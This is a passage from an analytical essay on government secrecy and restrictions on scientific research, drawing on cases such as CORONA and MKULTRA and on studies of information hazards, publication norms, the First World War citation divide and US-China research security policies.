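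Joseph and Poznansky treat the Air Force's refusal as evidence of what would have happened without internal secrecy. But in October 1957, before Eisenhower approved CORONA, the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed that satellites were feasible and made them seem more important. Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge this change and exclude the later period from their test, so the case cannot show that the Air Force would still have refused after Sputnik. Eisenhower also approved CORONA himself, so the secrecy probably did more to keep Congress from interfering than to protect researchers from their superiors, although the model allows for secrecy at any level of government.

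MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, is an example of research that promises a great deal but would disgrace anyone who authorized it. American officials were convinced that the Soviet Union and China already had such a method. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge and set aside $300,000 exempt from financial controls. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge. In San Francisco, sex workers brought unsuspecting men to a safe house, where CIA staff drugged and watched them. The program also experimented on prisoners overseas.

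Dulles had several chances to find out more about MKULTRA and did not take them. Frank Olson, a civilian who worked for the army, died in a fall from a hotel window weeks after the CIA secretly gave him LSD. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter that was not a formal reprimand, and the investigators did not examine the rest of the program. Maret (2018), in *Murky Projects and Uneven Information Policies*, found that secrecy also largely hid MKULTRA from the Psychological Strategy Board, a government body that dealt with psychological operations.

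Gottlieb eventually decided that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to use, and key parts of the program ended after nearly a decade. Joseph and Poznansky take this as a sign that he was an unscrupulous patriot who would not promote a method that failed. But a decade is a very long time for a pilot study, and outside critics might have ended it much sooner. Gottlieb never explained why he hid the worst experiments from his superiors, so his motive is inferred from the circumstances. He also destroyed the program's files on the spoken order of a later CIA director, Richard Helms.

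MKULTRA also shows a limit of the model, which includes harm to test subjects only as political damage to the officials. In the numerical example, the manager and the researcher both gain from the secret pilot, but the test subjects might lose far more than the two of them gain.

If the only political risk is embarrassment over wasted money, an agency might get the same benefit without secrecy by giving researchers a small budget to spend as they like and agreeing not to punish managers for failed pilots. Program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, already start and stop projects with little outside interference. But when a project is politically risky because it would abuse people, a manager's refusal to approve it protects those people, and getting around that refusal does harm even if the science succeeds.

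### Whether scientists can share too much

Restricting communication can also keep a field from giving up on a good idea too soon. If everyone hears about every result, a few unlucky results can persuade them all to abandon the idea at the same time. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Zollman (2007) illustrated this with four medical researchers and a new treatment that might be better or worse than the old one. Further work on the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one.

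The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think it is probably better test it. Suppose it is better, but both tests give bad results. Each bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

The most optimistic researcher begins with odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. Hearing both results lowers her odds to 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The others are even less hopeful, so nobody tests the treatment again and the group never finds its mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the optimist had known only her own result, she would have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another test.

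Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbors' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The circles found the better treatment more often but took much longer. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six people. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group.

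The two treatments in this simulation had nearly equal success rates, 50 and 50.1 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated it with larger differences between the rates, different amounts of data and up to 100 researchers. In groups of ten, with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

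A larger group also gained little from isolation, even with Zollman's original success rates. With 100 researchers, the circle always found the better treatment, and the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group. Few fields would accept taking nearly 100 times as long to gain less than one percentage point of reliability.

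Isolation therefore helps mainly when a small group has little data and has to choose between nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that such a group has better remedies than ignoring good evidence. Some researchers can keep testing an unpopular idea, or the field can require more data before accepting or rejecting an idea. In a 2016 preprint of the same paper, they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version is milder and mentions two experiments with human subjects that found some evidence for an effect like Zollman's.

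Secret projects may not produce the kind of isolation that helps in Zollman's model. The model's researchers all work on the same question, so one can keep testing an idea that others have dropped. Compartments in secret projects often separate people with different jobs, such as the staff at Oak Ridge and the physicists at Los Alamos. The Manhattan Project did explore rival methods of separating uranium, but by paying for several at once. Feynman sat in on the committee that compared them and was impressed by how carefully its members listened to one another.

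### A contest with early and late disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested how sharing affects problem-solvers in a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions. The contest drew 733 sign-ups. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that quickly and accurately identifies the gene segments in a DNA sequence. Software scored every submission.

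Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the entrants by skill and randomly divided them into three nearly equal groups. In the open group, everyone could read each submission's code as soon as it arrived. In the closed group, the code stayed hidden until the contest ended, although everyone could see the scores. The mixed group hid its code for the first week and shared everything in the second.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
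|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Hiding the code led to more effort and more variety. Active members of the closed group reported working about 14 hours each, compared with 10 in the open group. In the open group, 30 of the 33 people who submitted programs read other people's code, and they looked at 34 submissions on average. They converged on a few promising approaches and improved them, so the open group got a much better program than the closed group with less than a third as many attempts.

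The open group's success is evidence against keeping unfinished work secret, but each rule had only one trial, and the prizes differed. Each group had $2,000 in prize money, but half of the open group's went to people whose code had helped the winners. This left smaller prizes for the best programs and may have discouraged some entrants. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early disclosure always gives better results, and put more weight on the trade-off between reusing other people's work and trying many different approaches.

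That trade-off could favor secrecy on some problems. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes research on innovation policy, suggests that early disclosure is more useful when people already know an effective solution, and that late disclosure may be better when they don't. This is plausible because trying a variety of approaches is more useful when nobody knows which will work, but the contest covered only one problem, so it could not test this idea.

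Joseph and Poznansky suggest keeping a project secret at first and opening it later. The mixed group followed roughly that order, though its members had no managers to keep their work from. It tried almost as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score of the three groups, but its best program scored 17 points below the open group's best.

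## The case for restricting some research even if output falls

A restriction can be worthwhile even if it reduces scientific output, as long as the lost research would have done more harm than good. People who take this view can agree with most of what Kantrowitz and the 1970 task force wrote about the drawbacks of secrecy. They tolerate those drawbacks to keep dangerous results from people who would misuse them, and in a few cases they want the research itself to go more slowly.

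Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* mostly describes the costs, but he reminds officials that one purpose of classifying information is to delay an adversary. He tells them to weigh that delay against the delay to their own country's work, and to treat weapons of mass destruction as a special case.

### How true information can cause harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information can take several forms:

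- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable team can work out the details, and simply learning that a bomb is possible makes it more likely to try.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm, and experts who discuss the worst ones shorten the search.

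After a government explodes a bomb, it can still keep the blueprint secret, but not the idea. Clumsy secrecy can also make an attention hazard worse, because an adversary who notices the attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

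Bostrom also distinguished an "enemy hazard," the risk that an enemy grows stronger by learning something, from a "development hazard," which comes from progress itself. A development hazard arises, for example, when a technology is likely to cause a severe accident or is easy for many people to abuse. Staying ahead may make a country feel safe from an enemy hazard, but it offers little protection against a technology that any small group could use.

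Bostrom listed these hazards but did not estimate how common or serious they are. He thought the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. When a response is necessary, it need not involve secrecy, since a government can spend less on the research instead. He also repeated Kantrowitz's warning that people with access to secrets gain power from them, and advised outsiders to be skeptical when insiders ask for more secrecy.

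### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

The same paper can help one reader plan an attack and another prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tries to work out which effect is larger, and compares AI research with several older fields.

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expected it to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what a scientist releases. A new insight mostly helps very capable groups that had nearly discovered it themselves, while working code helps people who could not have written it from a description.

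Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the argument, which scientists sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise ten groups could each publish a dangerous result on the grounds that the other nine would. But a group that holds back achieves much less if the others do not follow the same rule.

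Defenders benefit if they learn something new from the paper, if a defense exists and if they can afford to put it in place. These conditions usually hold for software flaws. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and the company can send it to every user over the internet. Researchers therefore tend to publish software flaws after giving the company time to fix them.

Locks are much harder to repair. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys, so owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand.

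Some dangerous viruses have no vaccine, which removes one of the main ways that publishing research on them could protect people. The balance between harm and protection is even worse for uranium enrichment research. Shevlane and Dafoe considered what would have happened if scientists had published this research in the 1960s, when neither India nor Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. A centrifuge design would have helped either country to destroy the other's cities without helping anyone to build better shelters.

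"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" (2020) argues that AI is less like software security than many AI researchers assumed. In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied with arguments from software security, including that defenders needed the model to study the threat. But misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which can't be patched like software. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, relying on people's trust in a familiar voice.

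Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They reached this conclusion by reasoning about the field rather than counting cases of misuse. They also left out every benefit of publication other than security, such as economic growth and better science. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

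### Keeping a lead or delaying a rival

Defenders of secrecy often say that it gains time, which can mean two things. A government may want a long lead, meaning the time between its own success and its rival's. Or it may want to delay the date when anyone hostile has the knowledge, whoever gets it first. These aims can require opposite policies.

Suppose a country does some research openly and finishes in year 4. Its rival reads the results and copies them by year 5. If the country works in secret instead, its scientists progress a fifth more slowly and finish in year 5 (4 ÷ 0.8). The rival then has to find the result independently, and does so in year 5.5.

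A more distant rival would not find the result independently until year 9. But secrets leak, and this rival copies the work in year 8, three years after the country finishes it. If the work is open, the distant rival also copies it by year 5.

| | Country finishes | Rival has the result | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open work, either rival | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| Secret work, close rival | Year 5 | Year 5.5 | 6 months |
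| Secret work, distant rival | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |

Secrecy halves the country's lead over the close rival but delays that rival by six months. An official who wants the longest lead should publish, while one who wants to keep the knowledge from a hostile rival should choose secrecy. Secrecy against the distant rival both lengthens the lead and delays the rival, though the country still gets its own result a year later.

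With these numbers, secrecy delays the rival only if the rival would otherwise make the discovery independently after year 5, and it lengthens the lead only if that would happen after year 6. If the rival would succeed in year 4.5, secrecy doesn't delay it and lets it finish first. The choice therefore depends heavily on how close the rival is, which the rival is probably hiding too. If there are several hostile groups, the choice depends on the one that would make the discovery first.

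According to a 1946 report on America's wartime science, which Quist quotes, enemy scientists had often independently discovered techniques that the Americans were guarding, so secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage". Quist thinks scientists who make important discoveries in basic research usually have close rivals. After the discovery of fission, for example, groups in six countries began studying its military uses between the spring of 1939 and the end of 1940.

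Delay is also worth more if somebody uses the time to prepare. Six extra months might be enough to finish a vaccine or negotiate a treaty. But if the people who could build a defense can't read the secret work either, they may be no better prepared when the rival succeeds.

Bostrom suggested that a country far ahead of its rival in weapons might deliberately slow its research to the minimum pace that keeps an acceptable lead. His argument applies when secrets leak faster as the gap grows, so that the country can never stay more than about one generation ahead. Inventing new weapons more quickly would then not increase its lead. It would only bring both countries sooner to a level where war is more destructive.

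The case of the distant rival is similar. If the country finished its secret work in year 6 instead of year 5, the rival would copy it in year 9, when it would have found the result independently anyway. The lead would still be three years, and the world would have one more year before a hostile country had the knowledge. Slowing the work further would shorten the lead without delaying the rival.

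This policy is dangerous if the country is wrong about its rival. As Bostrom notes, many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. The fear turned out to be mistaken, but it was reasonable given what they knew when the project began. Few governments would slow down in those circumstances, and a country whose rival is close behind would lose its lead by doing so.

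### Classify it or leave it free

In the example, secrecy delays the country by a year because it covers all of the research. A government might still get much of the rival's delay, with less delay to its own work, by restricting only the most useful details, as Seitz's 1970 task force proposed when it advised classifying the late stages of design. Suppose this slows the country only slightly, so that it finishes in year 4.2. The close rival can read the early research but has to work out the design itself, and it finishes in year 5.4. The rival's delay is almost as long as under full secrecy, and the country's lead is 1.2 years, longer than with open work.

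In 1985, the US government under President Reagan adopted a narrow rule of this kind for university science in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covers "fundamental research", defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes industrial development, design and production because companies and governments ordinarily restrict their results from such work.

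Under the directive, a federal agency that funds fundamental research at universities and laboratories must decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money, and must review its grants from time to time. If the agency does not classify the research, nobody may restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The directive cites Corson's panel but has no middle category, such as the lighter controls the panel had wanted for part of microelectronics. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone after almost a decade of argument. Scientists could now know before starting a project whether they would be free to publish it.

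The exception for statutes mattered because Congress can restrict unclassified research by passing a law. In 2001 COGR, an association of American research universities, complained that Congress had moved all satellites out of the Commerce Department's export rules. The change covered research satellites, their scientific instruments and related data, even though NSDD-189 was still in force.

The directive's principles still "largely govern federal research policy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). In 2024 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found the principles still valid. But it listed several changes since 1985: civilian technology matters more to the military, universities work more closely with business, the internet has made research global, and China challenges America's technological and economic lead.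 JASON also noted concerns about China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which connects civilian research with the armed forces.

 

### Controls between secret and free

American agencies have responded mainly by controlling whom scientists work with, while leaving the results unclassified. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, told Congress in July 2026 that it planned to stop scientists from using its grants to collaborate with any organization on the government's restricted lists (Keiser, 2026, *Protecting American Innovation*). The Pentagon had recently adopted a similar rule.

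Before funding some unclassified research, NSF also examines the proposals for risks to national security. Its reviewers check the scientists' foreign positions and whether they have disclosed them, and consider the foreseeable security implications of the research itself.

Critics of such categories worry that they will spread. NSF began its reviews in fiscal 2025 with quantum information science, extended them in 2026 to many programs in its technology directorate, and expects to add more from late fiscal 2027. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) warns against "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". But it also calls for automated security checks of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

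There are good reasons to expect this kind of growth. Classification requires cleared staff, guarded storage and a formal decision, yet the 1970 task force still thought the Pentagon used it far too much. Officials could overuse a vague label such as "sensitive" even more easily, because applying it takes less work. Bostrom described a related danger, a "norm hazard", in which allowing convenient exceptions to the habit of telling the truth openly may weaken the habit itself.

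But NSF may have expanded its reviews because it found them useful, so their growth does not prove that they have gone too far. The agency describes the quantum reviews as a successful trial.

Supporters of intermediate controls can point out that classification is often far too severe. To stop a professor from working with a Chinese military laboratory, an agency that followed NSDD-189 strictly would have to classify the project, which would also exclude every American colleague without a clearance. A ban on that one collaboration would let the professor's other collaborations continue. Rules on dangerous pathogens similarly limit who may hold a virus without making all research on it secret.

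Corson's panel found that people pick up much more know-how from joint work than from papers. The panel didn't intend it, but this finding is another argument for limiting collaboration. If the finding is right, a government could restrict joint work while still letting papers be published, and a rival would miss much of what it needed. But American scientists would also lose whatever their foreign partners would have taught them.

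Supporters also have evidence that the contacts are common. The House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* describes about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners published between June 2023 and June 2025, more than 700 of which involved organizations tied to China's defense research and industry. These figures don't measure military gains. The Pentagon ordered damage assessments of selected cases.

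NSF's enforcement record is also hard to interpret. Keiser reports that the agency terminated 20 awards and suspended 72 after referrals from its inspector general, but those referrals can concern ordinary misuse of money as well as undisclosed foreign ties. NSF is funding research on how large the security risks are and how to measure their effects, so it is expanding the controls before it has good estimates of what they prevent. By December 2026 it had dropped some of its most controversial proposals for new grant rules, but *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that it still faced calls to revise its security policies.

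## What scientists lose when foreign research is cut off

American agencies are limiting work with foreign partners without a good estimate of how much research will be lost. The First World War separated scientists in different countries much more severely, and Iaria and colleagues used that separation to measure how much a scientist's output depends on foreign work.

The First World War split most of the scientific world into two camps, the Allies (including Britain, France and later the United States) and the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire). Both sides lost contact with excellent research. Before the war, scientists in Germany had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, those in Britain about 20 percent and those in France about 15 percent.

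Harvard's librarians stamped each issue of a journal when it arrived, so Iaria and colleagues could calculate the delays. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. It still took about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose much less, from 10 days before the war to 27 during it.

Scientists also met far less often during the war. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, the Allied boycott kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those held in 1924 and 1925. The organizers of the Solvay Conferences, small meetings of the world's leading physicists, invited only one German in those years, Albert Einstein. He declined in 1924 because they had invited none of his German colleagues. The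 boycott ended in 1926.

### How far the two camps drifted apart

Iaria and colleagues collected papers published in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930, along with their references. Most journals did not print where an author worked, so they looked up the authors in worldwide directories of university professors from 1900 and 1914. They also collected Nobel Prize nominations to see which research proved important.

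Among references to research from the previous five years, the share citing work from the other camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share citing work from the author's own country. That drop equaled about 85 percent of the other camp's prewar share.

The 85 percent figure combines the fall in references to the other camp's research with the rise in references to research from home, so it does not mean that 85 percent of the references to the other camp disappeared. The estimates imply that the other camp's share of references fell from about 26 percent to about 13 percent. For references to the other camp's very best research, the same measure gives a fall of 131 percent, which would be impossible if it counted only lost references.

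Authors in neutral countries did not reduce their citations of foreign research. Authors in the warring countries cited their allies' research less, but that drop was much smaller than the drop in citations of enemy research.

The subjects of the papers also diverged. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using software that recognizes related words, such as "manifold" and "topology". Titles from opposite camps became about half a standard deviation less similar, relative to titles from the same country. In Zollman's simulations, this kind of separation sometimes helps a field by preserving more ideas. Iaria and colleagues therefore did not assume that the divergence was harmful, and went on to examine what the scientists produced.

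### The effect on output

The study followed 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914, and compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research with those that had relied on the best research from home. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from what became the opposing camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 percent of American biologists'.

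After 1914, scientists who had relied on leading research from the opposing camp in World War I published less than those who had relied on research from home. The estimates imply that American biochemists each published about 0.15 fewer papers a year, or roughly 30 percent less, than they would have if their output had followed the same path as that of American biologists. For Italian physicists, who depended unusually heavily on the opposing camp, the implied loss was 55 percent compared with a field that cited leading research only from home. Both figures come from applying the average pattern across many fields and countries to each group, rather than from counting its missing papers directly.

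The loss was greatest for scientists who had relied on the very best work. The table shows the estimated change in a scientist's yearly papers, in standard deviations, for each extra percentage point of the field's prewar references to leading foreign rather than leading domestic research.

| Definition of leading research | From the other camp | From foreign countries in the same camp |
|---|---|---|
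| Top 1 percent | −0.017 | −0.008 |
| Top 3 percent | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Top 5 percent | −0.004 | −0.002 |

Iaria and colleagues defined the top 1 percent of papers by counting citations up to the present, almost a century after the papers appeared. This avoids treating work that was merely fashionable in 1913 as important, but nobody at the time could have used the measure to decide which journals to smuggle through a blockade. A government that wants to keep only the most valuable foreign research available would have the same difficulty identifying it.

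The quality of the work also seems to have fallen. Scientists in a field like American biochemistry became less likely to write a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. The estimated drop was as large as their entire prewar chance of writing one, but that chance was about one in a thousand per year and the sample contained 234 nominees, so the size of the drop is uncertain. These scientists also introduced fewer new scientific words, and fewer of their new words later appeared in patents. Because all three measures fell, it is less likely that these scientists only published fewer minor papers.

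Scientists whose prewar output was above the median for their field lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the others, but they had also published much more before the war. The less productive scientists lost a larger percentage of their prewar output, while the more productive scientists lost a larger percentage of their average output over the whole period from 1905 to 1930. The study is therefore good evidence that most of the missing research would have come from the more productive scientists, but not good evidence about which scientists needed foreign work most.

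### Lost knowledge or wartime disruption

A world war could reduce a scientist's output for many reasons unrelated to foreign journals. Students went to fight, and professors worked on weapons or worried about their families. These problems would distort the estimates only if they were worse in the fields that had relied on the other camp's research.

To rule out many other explanations, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same field, camp and year whose countries had relied on foreign work to different degrees. The main result held when they also accounted for fighting on a country's territory and for its military and civilian deaths. It also held when they counted only papers in journals from the scientist's own camp, so editors rejecting papers from the enemy cannot fully explain it.

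They also looked at the United States alone, where no battles took place. Output in the American fields that had relied on the other camp's research was rising before 1914 and then dropped sharply. This test covered only 11 fields, and the break in 1914 fell just short of statistical significance.

Scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar papers, so political hostility probably doesn't explain the missing references. The citation results also hardly changed when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, whom the other side particularly resented for their work on poison gas.

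The comparison with friendly foreign countries is less conclusive. Journals from allies arrived only weeks late, so scientists who had relied on them should have lost much less than those who had relied on enemy journals. Their estimated losses in the table are about half as large, but for the top 1 percent of research, chance could plausibly explain the difference between the two groups. The difference is clearer for the top 3 and 5 percent in the strictest comparison.

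The study also can't separate the effect of missing journals from that of missing conversations, since the war and the boycott stopped both. The difference matters for modern restrictions, which often limit collaboration but leave papers freely available. If most of the harm came from late journals, scientists today could avoid it by reading papers online, but online access would help much less if the harm came from losing personal contact with the best foreign scientists.

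Output in the affected fields had not recovered relative to other fields by 1930, four years after the boycott ended and several years after German journals began to arrive faster. This could mean that a field that falls behind takes a long time to catch up, or that something else about these fields had changed.

### Cheaper German books in the Second World War

The United States handled German science differently in World War II. Libraries bought German publications through Switzerland and other neutral countries, and government and library committees copied them onto microfilm. From 1942 the government also let American publishers reprint German scientific books without the copyright owners' permission.

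*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) covers 334 of these books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. The government gave publishers six-month licenses, and a publisher that charged too much risked losing its book to a competitor. Prices fell by an average of 25 percent. The price of one German handbook of biological methods dropped from $128 to $84.50.

Biasi and Moser wanted to know whether scientists then used the books more. American science was growing quickly, so citations in English would probably have increased anyway. To account for this, they compared citations by authors writing in English, most of whom were in the United States, with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages. They also made the same comparison for Swiss books, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral.

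The reprinted books gained 67 percent more citations in English than expected from these comparisons. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) reports the increase as 0.202 citations per book per year, so the percentage is large partly because most of the books had few citations to begin with.

Cheaper copies seem to have spread the books beyond the richest universities. By 1956 both wealthy and poor libraries held the reprints, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Stamps on library lending cards show that readers began borrowing the reprints around 1946, and that first loans peaked around 1955, when citations also rose. Scientists within 25 miles of a reprinted book increased their citations more than those farther away.

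The gains were larger in mathematics than in chemistry. Biasi and Moser explain that mathematicians need little more than pen and paper, so a new book can be enough to start a project, while a chemist may still lack a laboratory. If they are right, lifting restrictions on information will achieve less in fields where equipment or materials are scarce.

Some of these extra citations may not reflect additional research. A mathematician might have cited a cheap German book instead of an expensive Swiss one, which would have raised citations to the German books and lowered citations to the comparison group. Biasi and Moser therefore also looked at patents and PhDs. Patents that used knowledge from the books rose by 15 percent. Universities near the reprints produced 2.2 times as many new mathematics PhDs a year as universities farther away, but the publishers did not distribute the books at random.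 A university expanding its mathematics department would have had good reason to buy them.

The prominent German scientists who fled to America could also have drawn attention to German work. But they accounted for less than 15 percent of the citations, and leaving them out made little difference to the result.

Both world wars suggest that access to foreign research matters, though the scientists affected differed. In the Second World War, the reprints mainly helped people at poorer institutions, who could not afford the originals. In the First, even Harvard, with one of the best-funded libraries in the world, waited over a year for some German journals.

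### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

The collapse of the Soviet Union let researchers test whether ending scientific separation helps science, because many Soviet mathematicians moved abroad after 1992. NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) reports that more than 1,000 did so, with about 30 percent settling in the United States.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive. These Americans were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper. The Soviet mathematicians who arrived made up for the lost American output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the new arrivals greatly increased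 total output in mathematics.

These results seem to contradict the evidence from the two wars, but the Soviet mathematicians competed for jobs and journal space as well as bringing ideas. Iaria and colleagues cite this research as a case where outstanding newcomers can hurt their peers because the number of positions and journal pages is fixed. Reading a foreign paper doesn't create that competition, so the arrival of Soviet mathematicians is a poor test of what happens when research becomes easier to access.

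Because journal space is limited, counting papers can also understate improvements in mathematics. If journals publish about the same number of papers regardless of who writes them, better papers would replace weaker ones and the count would hardly rise. Some of the benefit would appear only in later work or in other fields.

### American scientists with partners in China

Recent American measures restrict collaboration far less than the First World War did. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigations.

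In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign partners were all in other countries. Very few in the first group were investigated, so any sizable effect on the group would have to come mostly from caution, lost partners or other indirect consequences.

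After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1 percent fewer papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, than expected from the comparison group's record. Citations to those papers fell by 10.1 percent. The scientists published slightly more outside PubMed, so their total number of papers fell by only about 1 percent.

The fall in citations does not prove that the research became worse. Papers written with Chinese partners may attract readers in China, and a scientist who gives up those partners could lose those readers. The fall still means that fewer people used the research, which is a loss even if its quality did not change.

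The pandemic is another possible explanation, since travel to China became especially difficult. But the gap between the two groups began to shrink in 2019, before the pandemic, and fields with more NIH money and more Chinese partners suffered larger losses. Both facts suggest that the investigations played a role. The pandemic may still have caused some of the later decline, and other disputes between the two countries were worsening at the same time.

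Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, who said they had less NIH money, found it harder to recruit students and collaborators from China, and were afraid to start new projects with Chinese institutions. Several had lost considerable time by changing topics. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

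The effects reached beyond medicine. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 scientists, engineers and mathematicians who had written at least three papers with Chinese partners with 13,685 similar researchers whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After U.S.-China relations worsened, the group with Chinese partners received 17.5 percent less federal funding than the comparison group's record would predict. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the group with Chinese partners had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others.

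Funding can fall because scientists apply for fewer grants, even if agencies don't reject more proposals. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which senior scientists reported applying for federal grants less often. A scientist who fears an investigation might decide that a grant is not worth the risk, and this would look the same as a rejection in the funding records.

Many scientists responded by changing topics. Those who did lost less funding on average, although they may have been more adaptable to begin with. In the fields with the highest dropout rates, such as nanotechnology and particle physics, changing topics was instead associated with larger losses. Papers on a scientist's new topics also tended to attract fewer citations.

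### Which collaborations survived

Wagner found that foreign collaboration on China's publications fell less in fields with military uses than in fields with few, the opposite of what a government trying to protect sensitive technology would want. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of papers with foreign co-authors fell by about 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science, materials science and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. These figures are approximate because Wagner's conference draft is not always consistent about the years they cover.

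Wagner argues that research security rules make every partnership more trouble, so scientists give up the ones they value least. The best researchers in a fast-moving field will put up with more paperwork to keep a partner they need. The rules would then end harmless collaborations while leaving in place most of those that raise security concerns.

Some evidence suggests that international collaborations are valuable. Between 2018 and 2022, China's papers with foreign co-authors received about 1.7 to 1.9 times the world average citations for their field and year. Its purely domestic papers started below the average and reached it only around 2024 or 2025. But strong scientists find foreign partners more easily, so the partnerships may not explain all of the difference.

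Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that China's domestic research grew especially quickly in health, which would lower the share of joint papers in that field even if no partnership ended. Wagner acknowledges this and does not claim to measure the effect of any policy. The data also combine China's partners from every country, so if a Chinese engineer replaced an American co-author with a German one, the share would stay the same even though the American rules had worked as intended.

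Wagner's findings are compatible with the losses that Li and colleagues found among American scientists in sensitive fields, because American partners could have suffered or withdrawn while China's total collaboration in those fields held up. A better test of deterrence would count joint papers between the United States and China in each field and compare them with the papers each country wrote with other partners.

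### What a count of papers leaves out

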